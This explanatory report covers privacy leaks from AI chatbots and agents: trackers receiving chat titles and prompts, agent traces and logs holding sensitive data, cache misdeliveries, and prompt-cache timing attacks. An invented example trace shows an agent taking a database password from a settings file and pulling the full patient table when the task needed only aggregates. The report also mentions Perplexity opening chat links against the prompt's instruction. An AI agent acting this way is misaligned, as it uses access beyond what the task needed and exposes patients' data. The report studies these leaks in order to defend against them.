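Bekos and colleagues saw Clarity collect prompts from the text box on two other services, ZenoChat and Writesonic, before the chat had a title. On Manus, the analytics tool Amplitude recorded the text of whatever the user clicked, including chat titles in the sidebar.

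Widgets are parts of a page that another company supplies, such as a map or a help button. When Jazlan and colleagues asked Genspark for a "pregnancy test near me", it displayed a Google map and included their exact words in the request to Google for that map. If the user is logged in to Google, the browser may send Google's cookies with the request.

Claude and Mistral's Le Chat used Intercom's customer support widget. Intercom received the user's name and email address when the chat page loaded, even if the user never opened the widget. LeakyLM also reports that on Claude, the widget sent Intercom the address of the current page about every two minutes.

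### Twenty chatbots in April 2026

*Tracking Conversations*, by Jazlan and colleagues, came out on 30 April 2026 and was revised on 13 May, according to PPC Land's *Your AI chatbot may be sharing your prompts with ad networks*. The researchers created a new account on each of 20 popular chatbots, sent the pregnancy test prompt in Chrome, and recorded the network traffic until the reply was complete. They then searched the traffic for the prompt, its keywords, the chat's address, and the user's name and email address, including compressed and hashed versions.

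Seventeen of the 20 chatbots contacted at least one outside company. Among the 15 that sent out a chat's address or identifier, SeaArt sent them to 12 destinations, the most of any. Meta AI, Gemini and DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. Gemini sent page titles to Google Analytics, but the researchers didn't count that as third-party sharing because Google owns both.

Jazlan and colleagues repeated the test in the private or temporary mode that seven of the chatbots offered. Five still contacted outside companies but sent them no content or identity data. LeakyLM seems to contradict this when it tells users that the data sharing it found applied "regardless of whether you used private or incognito mode". Jazlan and colleagues sent only one prompt in each private chat and started recording after the chat was open, so they could have missed something. Their result is still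 more specific, because LeakyLM doesn't show which data left which private chats.

All 20 services' privacy policies mentioned purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight didn't name the outside companies that the researchers saw receiving data. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn named some recipients but not Clarity, which was receiving the text of conversations.

### Four services in May 2026

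LeakyLM went online in early May 2026 with results for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. The researchers varied whether the user had logged in, paid, accepted cookies or used a private mode. This let them see when each tracker was active:

| Service | Sent whatever the user chose about cookies | Sent only if the user accepted optional cookies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Address and title to Google Analytics, on free accounts | Nothing further observed |
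| Claude | Address and email to Intercom | Address to Datadog, a monitoring service; events to advertising companies |
| Grok | Address and title to Google | Address and title to Meta and TikTok |
| Perplexity | Address and email to Datadog; hashed email to Singular, a marketing service | Nothing further reported |

Refusing cookies therefore made a large difference on Claude and Grok, and apparently none on ChatGPT.

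### Nine services in September 2026

The IMDEA group expanded this work in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, manuscript dated 16 September 2026). It adds Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Meta AI, and covers eight Android apps as well as the nine websites. According to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), the team ran the tests in Spain in May with health-related prompts. They tried ignoring, refusing and accepting cookies, and tested guest, free and paid accounts. They ran each combination once because pilot runs had given consistent results.

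Every service contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent out chat addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots. Zahn reports that five websites, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, sent addresses, and that Grok, Gemini and Le Chat sent titles. Perplexity's Android app sent what users typed to Wingify, which makes software for testing apps.

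After the researchers refused cookies, 80.8% of the outside services stayed active. That figure may overstate the problem, because an active service doesn't necessarily receive anything about a chat. Cornelißen's more useful finding is that trackers on four of the nine services kept collecting data after a refusal. The researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts, but they did not test company plans, so the results may not apply to an account provided by the Trial 214 manager's employer.

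### Forty-two platforms, measured in May and reported in October

*Penny for Your Prompts* appeared in October 2026, before its formal publication in 2027. Bekos and colleagues tested 25 general-purpose chatbots and 17 made for education, health or legal questions. They took their measurements from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May 2026 and accepted every cookie request.

In the first phase, the researchers used each service by hand while software recorded what the browser sent. With the general-purpose chatbots, they created an account, asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a new chat, and switched between the two chats. They searched the traffic to tracking companies for the full prompts and titles. This showed what each service sent, but not which action triggered it.

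In the second phase, the researchers tested nine of the general-purpose chatbots that had sent out titles or prompts, using VisibleV8, a modified browser that logs what every script on a page does. They tested five actions separately: sending a prompt, opening an earlier chat, deleting a chat, scrolling, and clicking an unrelated button. All nine chatbots sent the title when the user opened an earlier chat, but only six sent the title or prompt when the user first submitted a question. A test that stops after one reply, like the one in April, could miss some leaks. Writesonic sent a chat's title to Google Analytics even when the user deleted the chat.

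Of the 42 platforms, 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent prompts word for word, including some about anxiety or immigration status. Among the seven health chatbots, only the companion mode of iAsk leaked data. The study also includes iAsk in its education group.

The researchers then checked whether the same company could connect a chat to a name. Of the 25 general-purpose chatbots, 13 sent out titles or prompts:

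- Eleven of the 13 also sent the user's email address to a tracker.
- Eight of those 11 sent the email address and the chat data to the same company.
- Two of the eight, Writesonic and You.com, put both in a single request, and another four attached a shared identifier that would let the company match them.
- The last two, Kimi and PolyBuzz, sent nothing that directly linked the two, so the company would have to rely on clues such as the user's internet address.

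The specialised chatbots were worse in this respect. All eight that leaked chat data also sent the user's email address, seven of them to the same company. AI Lawyer sent the title and the email address together in one request, to both Meta and ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

These figures show only what companies were able to connect. The study didn't examine whether Google or Meta had built profiles from chat titles or used them to choose adverts.

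### Why the results differ

The studies looked for different data, so a service can do badly in one and well in another. Claude and Perplexity are not among the 21 platforms that sent titles to trackers in *Penny for Your Prompts*, but both sent chat addresses in the IMDEA tests. *Penny for Your Prompts* searched for complete titles and prompts, so it would not have counted the shortened question in a Perplexity address.

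| Study | Published | Services | Cookies and accounts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jazlan and colleagues | April 2026 | 20 websites | New accounts; cookie choice not given | 15 sent addresses or identifiers |
| LeakyLM | May 2026 | 4 websites | Cookies accepted and refused; guest, free and paid accounts | All 4 sent addresses |
| Oliveira and colleagues | September 2026 | 9 websites, 8 apps | Cookies ignored, refused and accepted; guest, free and paid accounts | 6 websites and 3 apps sent chat data |
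| Bekos and colleagues | October 2026 | 42 websites | Cookies accepted; free accounts where needed | 21 sent titles, 9 sent prompts |

Gemini's result depends on whether Google's own advertising and analytics services count as third parties. The September study counted them, whereas Jazlan and colleagues did not. Both approaches are reasonable, but even if no outside company received anything from Gemini, Google Analytics still received the title.

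The user's country and cookie choices also affect what trackers receive. Bekos and colleagues accepted all cookies from an American address, so their figures may be too high for someone in Europe who refuses cookies. They did not test how much refusing would have reduced tracking.

The session replay results are harder to reconcile. Jazlan and colleagues saw prompts from Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn reach Clarity, but *Penny for Your Prompts* lists none of the three among the services that sent prompts, although the tests were only weeks apart. The companies may have changed their settings. The later study may also have missed some prompts, since Jazlan and colleagues decompressed the recorded data before searching it and Bekos and colleagues don't mention doing so.

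Few of these tests involved repeated runs, and the reviewers of *Penny for Your Prompts* raised this as a concern. A single result for one service is therefore not a good basis for choosing a chatbot. The broad finding is more secure, because three research groups or publications using different methods all found chat data going to advertising and analytics companies.

### The dispute over IMDEA's claims

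IMDEA Networks announced its May results under the headline "Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think". In *LeakyLM*, a blog post named after the website it criticises, ndurner replied that the researchers had framed their findings more dramatically than the evidence allowed. A leaked web address could let a tracker read the conversation only on Grok and in some Perplexity chats. ndurner argued that, for ChatGPT and Claude, the evidence showed that outside companies received web addresses, titles or topics, cookies and email addresses. The post calls this a privacy concern but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense.

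This criticism is right about the addresses. LeakyLM says that the data Claude sent to Intercom was enough to "identify and access the specific conversation", but its own table shows that Claude's permalinks open only for their owners.

The criticism is less convincing about chat titles. A company that receives the title "Liver toxicity in Trial 214, interim data" learns the most sensitive fact in the manager's chat without reading the chat itself. In LeakyLM's tests, ChatGPT was sending titles to Google Analytics, which therefore received more than technical metadata.

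LeakyLM states that some trackers could read conversations, but that it has no evidence that any did. Zahn reports that the researchers said the same about the September study. In that study, they also placed test links in Grok chats to see whether anyone would open them. Cornelißen reports 70 visits from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days. The visits show that something was opening links from those chats, but not that a tracking company was responsible. Perplexity repeatedly opened the test links in its users' chats, even when the prompt told it not to, so some of the visits to Grok's links may have come from xAI's own systems.

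### Trackers that companies have removed

Perplexity stopped sending chat addresses to Meta's tracker on 3 April 2026, before any of the four studies came out. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that Bekos and colleagues had seen collecting chat data, and the researchers confirmed the removal before submitting their paper. TheLawGPT, a legal chatbot, changed its tracker's settings after the researchers reported the problem. Four other companies passed the report on to the relevant teams, and two more acknowledged it.

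The services may still track users despite these changes. *Penny for Your Prompts* examined only what the browser sent, so it can't rule out that Grok's servers still forward events to Meta and TikTok. Grok's permalinks were still open to anyone on 10 September, according to Cornelißen. OpenAI added a note about third-party trackers to its privacy policy on 15 August, but the researchers don't say whether their work prompted it.

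### Lawsuits and regulators

A plaintiff using the name Doe filed a US class action against Perplexity, Meta and Google on 31 March 2026. Perplexity removed Meta's tracker three days later, which LeakyLM describes as probably a response to the suit. Two class actions against OpenAI, *Lim* and *Couture*, followed in May.

The three complaints allege that trackers on the companies' websites sent details of users' conversations to third parties. In the OpenAI case that ndurner describes, the plaintiffs allege that the company unlawfully disclosed users' queries, chat topics and identifiers linked to their email addresses to Meta and Google. Bekos and colleagues cite all three complaints but don't report a ruling in any of them.

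The measurements support some of the factual claims. LeakyLM found that Perplexity had sent chat addresses to Meta. Bekos and colleagues saw ChatGPT send chat titles to Meta and the user's email address to Google. They did not find ChatGPT sending full prompts to trackers, so their study supports the allegation about topics better than the one about queries. A court would also have to decide what users had agreed to and whether the law forbids this kind of sharing, and traffic recordings can't settle either question.

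In Europe, the IMDEA researchers reported their findings to data protection authorities on 13 April. Spain's authority asked for the subject to be discussed at a June meeting of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. Cornelißen notes that the September manuscript doesn't give the outcome.

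## Logs and traces of agent runs

Developers who run an agent often keep a trace of each run. The trace can contain everything the agent read, wrote and tried before it answered, whereas a tracker on a chat page usually receives a title or an address.

### One run of the Trial 214 agent

Suppose the drug company's software team has built its own agent, and the manager asks it how liver side effects vary with dose. A trace of the run might look like this invented record, which is much shorter than a real one:

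| Step | Text in the trace |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Compare liver side effects by dose in Trial 214. No patient names, please." |
| Retrieved text | From a letter to the safety board: "Anna Berg, 62, developed liver failure on 3 March." |
| Tool arguments | `query(db="postgres://reader:Maple-4471@trials", sql="SELECT * FROM patients")` |
| Error | "Could not connect to postgres://reader:Maple-4471@trials: server busy" |
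| Tool result, second attempt | 312 rows with each patient's name, age, hospital, dose and side effects |
| Answer | "Liver side effects were about twice as common at the higher dose." |

The manager sees only the answer, which contains no one's name. The trace also holds a patient's name and illness, the whole patient table, and the database password Maple-4471, which the agent found in a settings file. The password appears twice because the error message repeats the address that failed, which includes the password.

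OpenAI's *Tracing*, a guide for developers who use its Agents API, describes a trace as a set of spans, one for each recorded step. The span for a model response holds the model's input and output, and the span for a tool call holds the arguments and the result. In one run in the guide, which lasted 1 minute 37 seconds, a main agent and two subagents produced 11 model responses, made 10 tool calls and used 252,468 tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

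The same data can appear in several spans. The patient rows would be in the span for the database query and again in the input to the next model response, because the model had to read them to write its answer. Removing the rows from the trace would require finding both copies.

Developers keep traces to find faults. If the agent had given the wrong rate of side effects, the team couldn't tell from the running time and token count whether the agent had queried the wrong table, lost some rows or misread a correct result. Developers can also score many traces against set criteria, which OpenAI's *Trace grading* recommends for finding errors at scale.

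### Why redacting the answer doesn't clean the trace

By the time a filter checks the final answer, the software has already recorded the earlier steps.

El Yagoubi and colleagues tested such filters in the AgentLeak benchmark. In scenarios without an attacker, an output filter cut the share of runs with a leak in the final answer from 48% to 1%, but the rate for messages between agents and shared memory stayed at 31%. Instructions to protect privacy cut the final-answer rate to 19%, but the rate for messages and shared memory only to 29%.

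In the main experiment, the scenarios gave the agents a median of 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. The researchers ran every scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. The single agent leaked data in its final answer in 43.2% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the pair. But the pair also used internal messages and shared memory, and when leaks there are counted too, it leaked data in 68.9% of runs.

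In the paper's data, an audit that checks only final answers misses about 60% of the runs that leaked at all. The paper says such an audit misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs that had a clean answer and an internal leak.

Every model leaked data more often in internal messages than in final answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of internal messages and 3.3% of final answers, and GPT-4o in 76.8% and 17.2%. Hidden leaks were most common in healthcare, where 62.4% of runs leaked data internally but not in the final answer.

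The researchers tested logs on a smaller scale, with 100 scenarios for each of the five models. Agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of these scenarios, depending on the model, and the data appeared in the logs even more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 74% for tools and 85% for logs. The logs included the model's reasoning, so they could contain data that the agent considered but decided not to send.

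Attacks don't seem to explain the high leak rates in the main experiment, although half of its scenarios involved one. Data leaked through internal messages in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attacker. In the paper's separate test of four agent frameworks, however, only 28% to 35% of runs without an attacker leaked data this way. The paper attributes the difference to attacks in the main experiment, but its own breakdown contradicts that. The leak rate is therefore less certain than the finding that internal messages leak more than answers do.

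Redacting the internal messages worked better. A prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Simple text patterns would not have been enough because agents often paraphrase, for example by writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnostic code. On a labelled test set, filters that looked for known markers and formats, such as the Social Security number format, found only 18% of the leaks.

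### Where the copies go

The software team might build its agent with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit that sends traces to OpenAI's servers every few seconds by default. The toolkit's guide, also called *Tracing*, describes two easily confused commands for sending them elsewhere. `set_trace_processors()` replaces OpenAI as the destination, whereas `add_trace_processor()` adds a second destination, so OpenAI still receives every trace.

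OpenAI may receive traces even if the agent runs on another company's model. The guide describes this as a free way to use OpenAI's dashboard. Developers can also download traces from the Agents API and load them into another monitoring tool. Deleting the original traces would not remove those copies.

A trace can also expose data to people who don't have access to the original source. At the drug company, perhaps only five people are allowed to open the Trial 214 database, but if the agent's traces go to a dashboard that the whole software team uses, everyone on the team can read the patient rows there. Some monitoring services can limit this. LangWatch, for example, can hide the text of a trace from people outside a chosen group while still showing them its cost and running time.

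### What developer tools record by default

Developer tools differ in whether their traces include the text of prompts and tool results by default. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises toolmakers not to record instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, and makes recording tool arguments and results optional. If a developer needs sensitive text from a live product, the conventions recommend storing it separately and putting only a reference in the trace. A company can then let engineers see running times without showing them sensitive text such as patient data.

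These conventions are still in development, and a tool can use OpenTelemetry's format without following its privacy advice. An add-on called *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* records prompts and replies by default. But OpenTelemetry leaves them out in the setup that the monitoring company SigNoz describes for the same OpenAI toolkit.

| Tool | Text of prompts and replies in traces by default? | How a developer changes it |
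|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, with tool inputs and outputs | Set `trace_include_sensitive_data` to false, or turn tracing off |
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | No | Opt in |
| *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation* | Yes | Set `TRACELOOP_TRACE_CONTENT` to false |
| OpenTelemetry as set up by SigNoz | No | Set a variable to true |
| Sentry's Python SDK, version 3.0 and later | Yes, with tool inputs and outputs | Turn off inputs, outputs or both |
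| Sentry's Python SDK, earlier versions | No | Opt in |

OpenAI's setting has "sensitive data" in its name, so the company must have expected traces to contain some. A code change on GitHub (2025) lets developers turn the setting off for a whole app with one environment variable, which is defined outside the program's code. If they don't set the variable, it defaults to "true" and the setting stays on.

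Before version 3.0, Sentry's Python toolkit treated prompts and tool results as personal data and left them out by default. Version 3.0 reversed that default, so a team that upgraded without noticing could start sending Sentry the text of every run.

Sentry's automatic scrubbing of the traces it receives used to skip the fields that hold an agent's prompts and tool results. It now removes email addresses, credit card numbers, international bank account numbers, US Social Security numbers and bearer tokens (a type of login credential) from those fields if the default scrubbers are on. Sentry keeps the list short so that people can still read the conversations. In the example trace, Anna Berg's name and illness and the other patients' rows would remain. The database password doesn't fit any of the five categories either.

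LangWatch's default redaction should catch that password, since it covers passwords in database addresses. The company says it redacts by default because traces from coding agents are "full of live credentials". LangWatch sells trace monitoring and gives no figure to support this, but the claim is plausible because coding agents routinely open settings files and run commands that need a login.

Turning off one kind of record may leave another on. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that new runs stopped appearing among the traces after they disabled the toolkit's tracing. The developer had also set two variables meant to keep model and tool data out of the logs, but the data still appeared on the Logs page of OpenAI's dashboard. The likely explanation is that the variables control the log the toolkit writes on the developer's machine, while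 OpenAI keeps a separate record of the requests it receives.

### DeepSeek's open log database

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a database of DeepSeek's logs that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Its researchers listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and checked them for unusual open ports, the numbered entry points through which a server accepts connections. Two ports led to the database, and the researchers could run commands on it from a web browser.

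One table contained more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats and API keys in plain text. Visitors also had full control over the database's contents. Depending on how the database was configured, an intruder might also have been able to read passwords and files from the server.

Wiz found the database within minutes, and DeepSeek secured it promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) covered the disclosure that week. The researchers only looked at what the database contained, so they didn't establish how many people's chats were in it. The number of log entries doesn't show this either, because one chat can produce many entries and some entries may contain no chat. Wiz doesn't report whether anyone else had accessed the database before its researchers did.

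This database contained chats from people who had only used the chatbot, whereas the DeepSeek chats that appeared in Google in 2026 came from users who had created share links. No account privacy setting could have protected the people in the database, because the log server had no password.

### The breach at Mixpanel

A company can secure its own servers and still lose data through a supplier. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used the website for its API. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel learned on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had got into its systems and exported a dataset. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) reports that the attack began with a fraudulent text message. Mixpanel has more than 11,000 corporate customers.

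Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. The dataset could include users' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, account identifiers and the websites they had come from. It did not include chats, API requests, passwords or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned that criminals could use the details to write convincing fake emails.

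In its first announcement, OpenAI named only API users as affected. On 19 December, it clarified that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website. OpenAI said it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else.

The attacker got no conversations because Mixpanel held none. tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026), a blog post on monitoring tools, argues that a breach at a service that stores full traces would expose the most sensitive text users ever typed. Any company that sends out its full traces can reasonably worry about this, although the Mixpanel breach is not evidence that it has happened. Users might also have trouble understanding a warning about such a breach, since most would never have heard of the supplier.

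### Transcripts on the user's computer

An agent may also leave a record on the machine where it runs. Claude Code, for example, saves plain-text transcripts, and ChatGPT's Mac app used to store conversations unencrypted. Fortune (2024) reports that the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed this out in July 2024. OpenAI then updated the app to encrypt the conversations. Before the update, an attacker who got into the computer, such as through a malicious program, could have read the chats without the user's ChatGPT password.

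Local transcripts become public more easily if they end up in a code repository. Suppose a programmer at the drug company saves a transcript in the project folder to show colleagues how the agent fixed a bug. If the programmer later uploads the whole folder to a public GitHub repository, the transcript becomes public too, including the database password and any patient rows the agent read during testing.

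A settings file can cause the same problem even if it contains no conversation. Some coding agents save a list of commands the user has approved, so they don't have to ask again. If one of those commands included a password, the list contains it too.

Deleting the file from the project afterwards is not enough, because the repository keeps earlier versions and anyone who has already copied it has the password too. The team would have to change the password so that the old one stops working, but there is no comparable fix for a patient's leaked diagnosis.

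### How long traces last

According to tianpan.co, the monitoring service LangSmith keeps an ordinary trace for 14 days but one with user feedback for 400, and customers of its hosted version can't change this. Keeping those traces longer is sensible because developers learn most from the runs that users complained about. But if the manager clicked thumbs-down on the agent's answer, the patient rows could stay on LangSmith's servers for more than a year, and the manager would have no way of knowing that the click had this effect.

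Some API customers can avoid the problem through Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts and replies. According to the toolkit's guide, customers with this arrangement can't use tracing on OpenAI's dashboard.

Courts can also extend retention. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI had to keep temporary and deleted chats indefinitely, although it usually cleared deleted chats within 30 days.

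The order covered ChatGPT's free and personal paid plans, its Team plan for small businesses, and ordinary API customers. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with Zero Data Retention were exempt. If the drug company had built its agent on OpenAI's API without Zero Data Retention, the order would have applied to its data, even though the company had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order, which could include chats deleted that summer.

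The news publishers separately sought a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. The order gave the publishers' side access for the lawsuit under court confidentiality rules and did not make the chats public.

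## How caches expose data to the wrong reader

Unlike logs, caches are rarely read by people. Software fills, reads and empties them to deliver pages and replies faster. Data can still escape if the software gives a stored item to the wrong person, if the speed of a reply reveals what somebody else sent, or if a copy stays readable after the owner has closed access to the original.

### When one user receives another's data

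A cache stores each item under a key, a label that the software uses to find the item again. Suppose the drug company's agent caches its answers to save money, and its developers use the text of the question as the key. The manager of Trial 214 types "Summarise my latest file", and the software stores the answer. When the marketing colleague types the same words an hour later, the software finds the stored answer and shows the colleague a summary of the manager's file.

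| | Key without the user | Key with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | `summarise my latest file` | `user17:summarise my latest file` |
| Colleague's request | `summarise my latest file` | `user42:summarise my latest file` |
| What the colleague gets | The manager's summary of the trial | A new summary of the colleague's own file |

If the cache key doesn't include the user, the software returns any matching answer, including one stored for someone else, without running the model or checking who is asking. Adding the user to the key fixes this. Developers can easily miss the bug because someone who tests the agent alone only gets their own answers.

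Even with correct keys, a reply can go to the wrong person if the software mixes up its connections to the cache. This happened at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in Redis, a program often used for caching, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for replies. If the manager had been using ChatGPT that morning, the fault could have gone like this:

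1. The manager opens ChatGPT, and the server asks Redis for the manager's list of chats.
2. The manager closes the tab, and the server cancels the request. Redis has already received it and sends the list anyway.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with the list still waiting in it.
4. A stranger opens ChatGPT. The server uses the same connection to ask for the stranger's chats and takes the first reply in the queue, which is the manager's list.

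The stranger would then see the title "Liver toxicity in Trial 214, interim data". The mix-up usually only caused an error, but if the leftover data matched the type the server expected, the server accepted it as valid.

The bug was in an open-source library, redis-py. It began to affect many more requests at 1 a.m. Pacific time, when OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in cancellations. Some users saw the titles of other people's chats, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, billing addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few of these subscribers' details were shown to anyone, because another subscriber would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page at the right time.

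OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the library's maintainers a patch, and added checks that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Such checks would also stop the marketing colleague from getting the manager's summary, provided the cache recorded who owned the summary.

### Reports of misdelivered answers since 2025

Later reports are harder to judge because a language model can invent text that looks like someone else's data. In July 2025, a security researcher warned publicly that an OpenAI transcription model was returning other users' answers, including a detailed financial report on a company in Kazakhstan. OpenAI replied that recordings that were too long had reached the model as an empty prompt, so the model had built a reply from a random first token. The researcher accepted this explanation and apologised. Most of the figures in the financial report were suspiciously round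 and didn't match the company's public filings.

On 5 June 2026, developers reported that Claude's API had sent them answers unrelated to their prompts. *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes a screenshot of a user's window showing an unfamiliar task, an article about Colombian sport. *AI API security* (2026), a blog post from the browser security vendor cside, compares the reports to the ChatGPT fault and explains how shared caches and connections can cause such mix-ups under heavy load. But cside can't see inside Anthropic's servers and treats the leak as unconfirmed.

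Anthropic's incident report described elevated errors in five models between 15:08 and 18:27 UTC and did not mention exposed data, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* (2026). Two days later, 新智元 wrote that the company had neither confirmed nor denied a leak.

These reports may well be true, but a fault that lost or garbled prompts could have produced the same screenshots. Better evidence would be a customer recognising their own prompt in a stranger's reply, and none of these reports includes such a case.

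*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, during ordinary use, gave Uzonyi detailed medical information that didn't come from his account or files. He reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security flaws. Reviewers first closed the report as "Not reproducible". They reopened it, rated it critical and paid $2,000 after an internal review found a real technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem.

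Uzonyi contradicts himself on the most important point, whether OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user. He writes in the abstract that it did, but later that it did not. He suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in a prompt cache or a document search that failed to separate users, but had no way to test either. The case therefore shows that ChatGPT had a serious fault, but not that a cache caused it or that a real patient's data leaked.

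Uzonyi argues that reviewers should compare such reports with the company's records before dismissing them, especially if they contain specific personal details. This is sensible because only the company can make that comparison. But specific details alone are weak evidence, as the invented Kazakh report showed.

### What a fast reply can reveal

A prompt cache stores a model's calculations for reuse, and doesn't give one user's text to another. Before a model answers, it has to process every token of the prompt, which takes time and computing power. In the usual type of chat model, the result for each token depends only on the tokens before it. So if two prompts start with the same 3,000 tokens, the provider can store its calculations for that opening and reuse them, even if the prompts end differently. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input on its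 GPT-5 models.

The reply to a cached prompt tends to start sooner. If all customers share one cache, an outsider can send a guess at the opening of someone else's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent the same opening.

One fast reply is weak evidence that a prompt was cached, since the network or the server may have been less busy. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compared two large groups of response times. For the first group, an attacker account sent new prompts made of random letters, which no cache could contain. For the second, a victim account sent a random prompt, and the attacker then sent another with the same first 95%. The researchers controlled both accounts, so they didn't probe any real customer's prompts.

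If the accounts don't share a cache, both groups should have the same spread of times. The researchers measured the difference with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let F₁(t) be the share of replies in the first group that started within t seconds, and F₂(t) the same share for the second. The test finds the largest gap in the expected direction:

D = max over t of [F₂(t) − F₁(t)]

With n times in each group, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of D or more is roughly e^(−nD²). Suppose the gap was widest after 0.4 seconds, when 70% of the replies in the second group had started but only 30% in the first. D is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and with 250 times in each group, as in the study, the probability is e^(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Gu and colleagues required a probability below 10⁻⁸, which takes a gap of about 27 percentage points, and they set a stricter limit when they ran several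 tests on one service.

### Which providers shared their caches

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers. They detected prompt caching at eight and caches shared between unrelated customers at seven, including Microsoft's Azure, Perplexity and Fireworks. OpenAI was among the seven only because of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for search. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared a cache only within one customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation stated.

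A negative result in the audit doesn't prove that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek had one, and its replies included the number of tokens that came from it, but the researchers couldn't detect it from the timing.

The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as separating customers' caches or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model. Giving each user a separate cache removes the risk to other users' prompts. It should also slow responses only slightly, because different people rarely begin their prompts with the same long text.

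Fahey later tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, in November and December 2025, and found no cache sharing between accounts, which suggests that the separation worked. Fireworks had shared its cache between customers a year earlier. Fahey then sent the same kind of requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models with one account, and showed how a middleman can undo the separation. OpenRouter normally uses its own login with each provider, so the provider treats all OpenRouter customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

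| Provider | Two accounts, used directly | Two OpenRouter accounts, default setup | Two OpenRouter accounts, each with its own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Every test request reported cached tokens | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in timing | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | 4.8% of test requests reported cached tokens | No sharing found |

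Groq's API replies included the number of cached tokens, so an attacker could detect the cache sharing by reading that number. Timing alone would not have revealed it.

The OpenAI result is weaker. Fahey had decided to count such reports as proof of sharing only if they appeared in more than half of the requests, and they appeared in 4.8%. Still, the prompts were random, so even a few matches are hard to explain without some sharing.

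OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see his code, but he got no reply after giving it access. Customers can avoid the problem by supplying their own provider key, though they lose some of OpenRouter's convenience and price advantages. Fahey would prefer that OpenRouter send an identifier for each customer and that providers keep a separate cache for each one.

### How much an outsider could learn

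In practice, an outsider could do little more than confirm a guess about a prompt's text. If the Trial 214 agent started every prompt with the same long, confidential instructions, a rival who had obtained a copy could check whether anyone was still using them. Someone without a copy would have to guess the text exactly, from the first token.

In theory, an attacker could recover a prompt by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that gave a fast reply. Gu and colleagues could not make this work because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong token would ruin every later guess. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. Timing also became less informative for prompts below about 1,000 tokens.

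Fahey wrongly cites their paper as demonstrating this kind of reconstruction on major providers; the paper reports the opposite. Fahey's own tests detected shared caches but didn't recover anyone's prompt.

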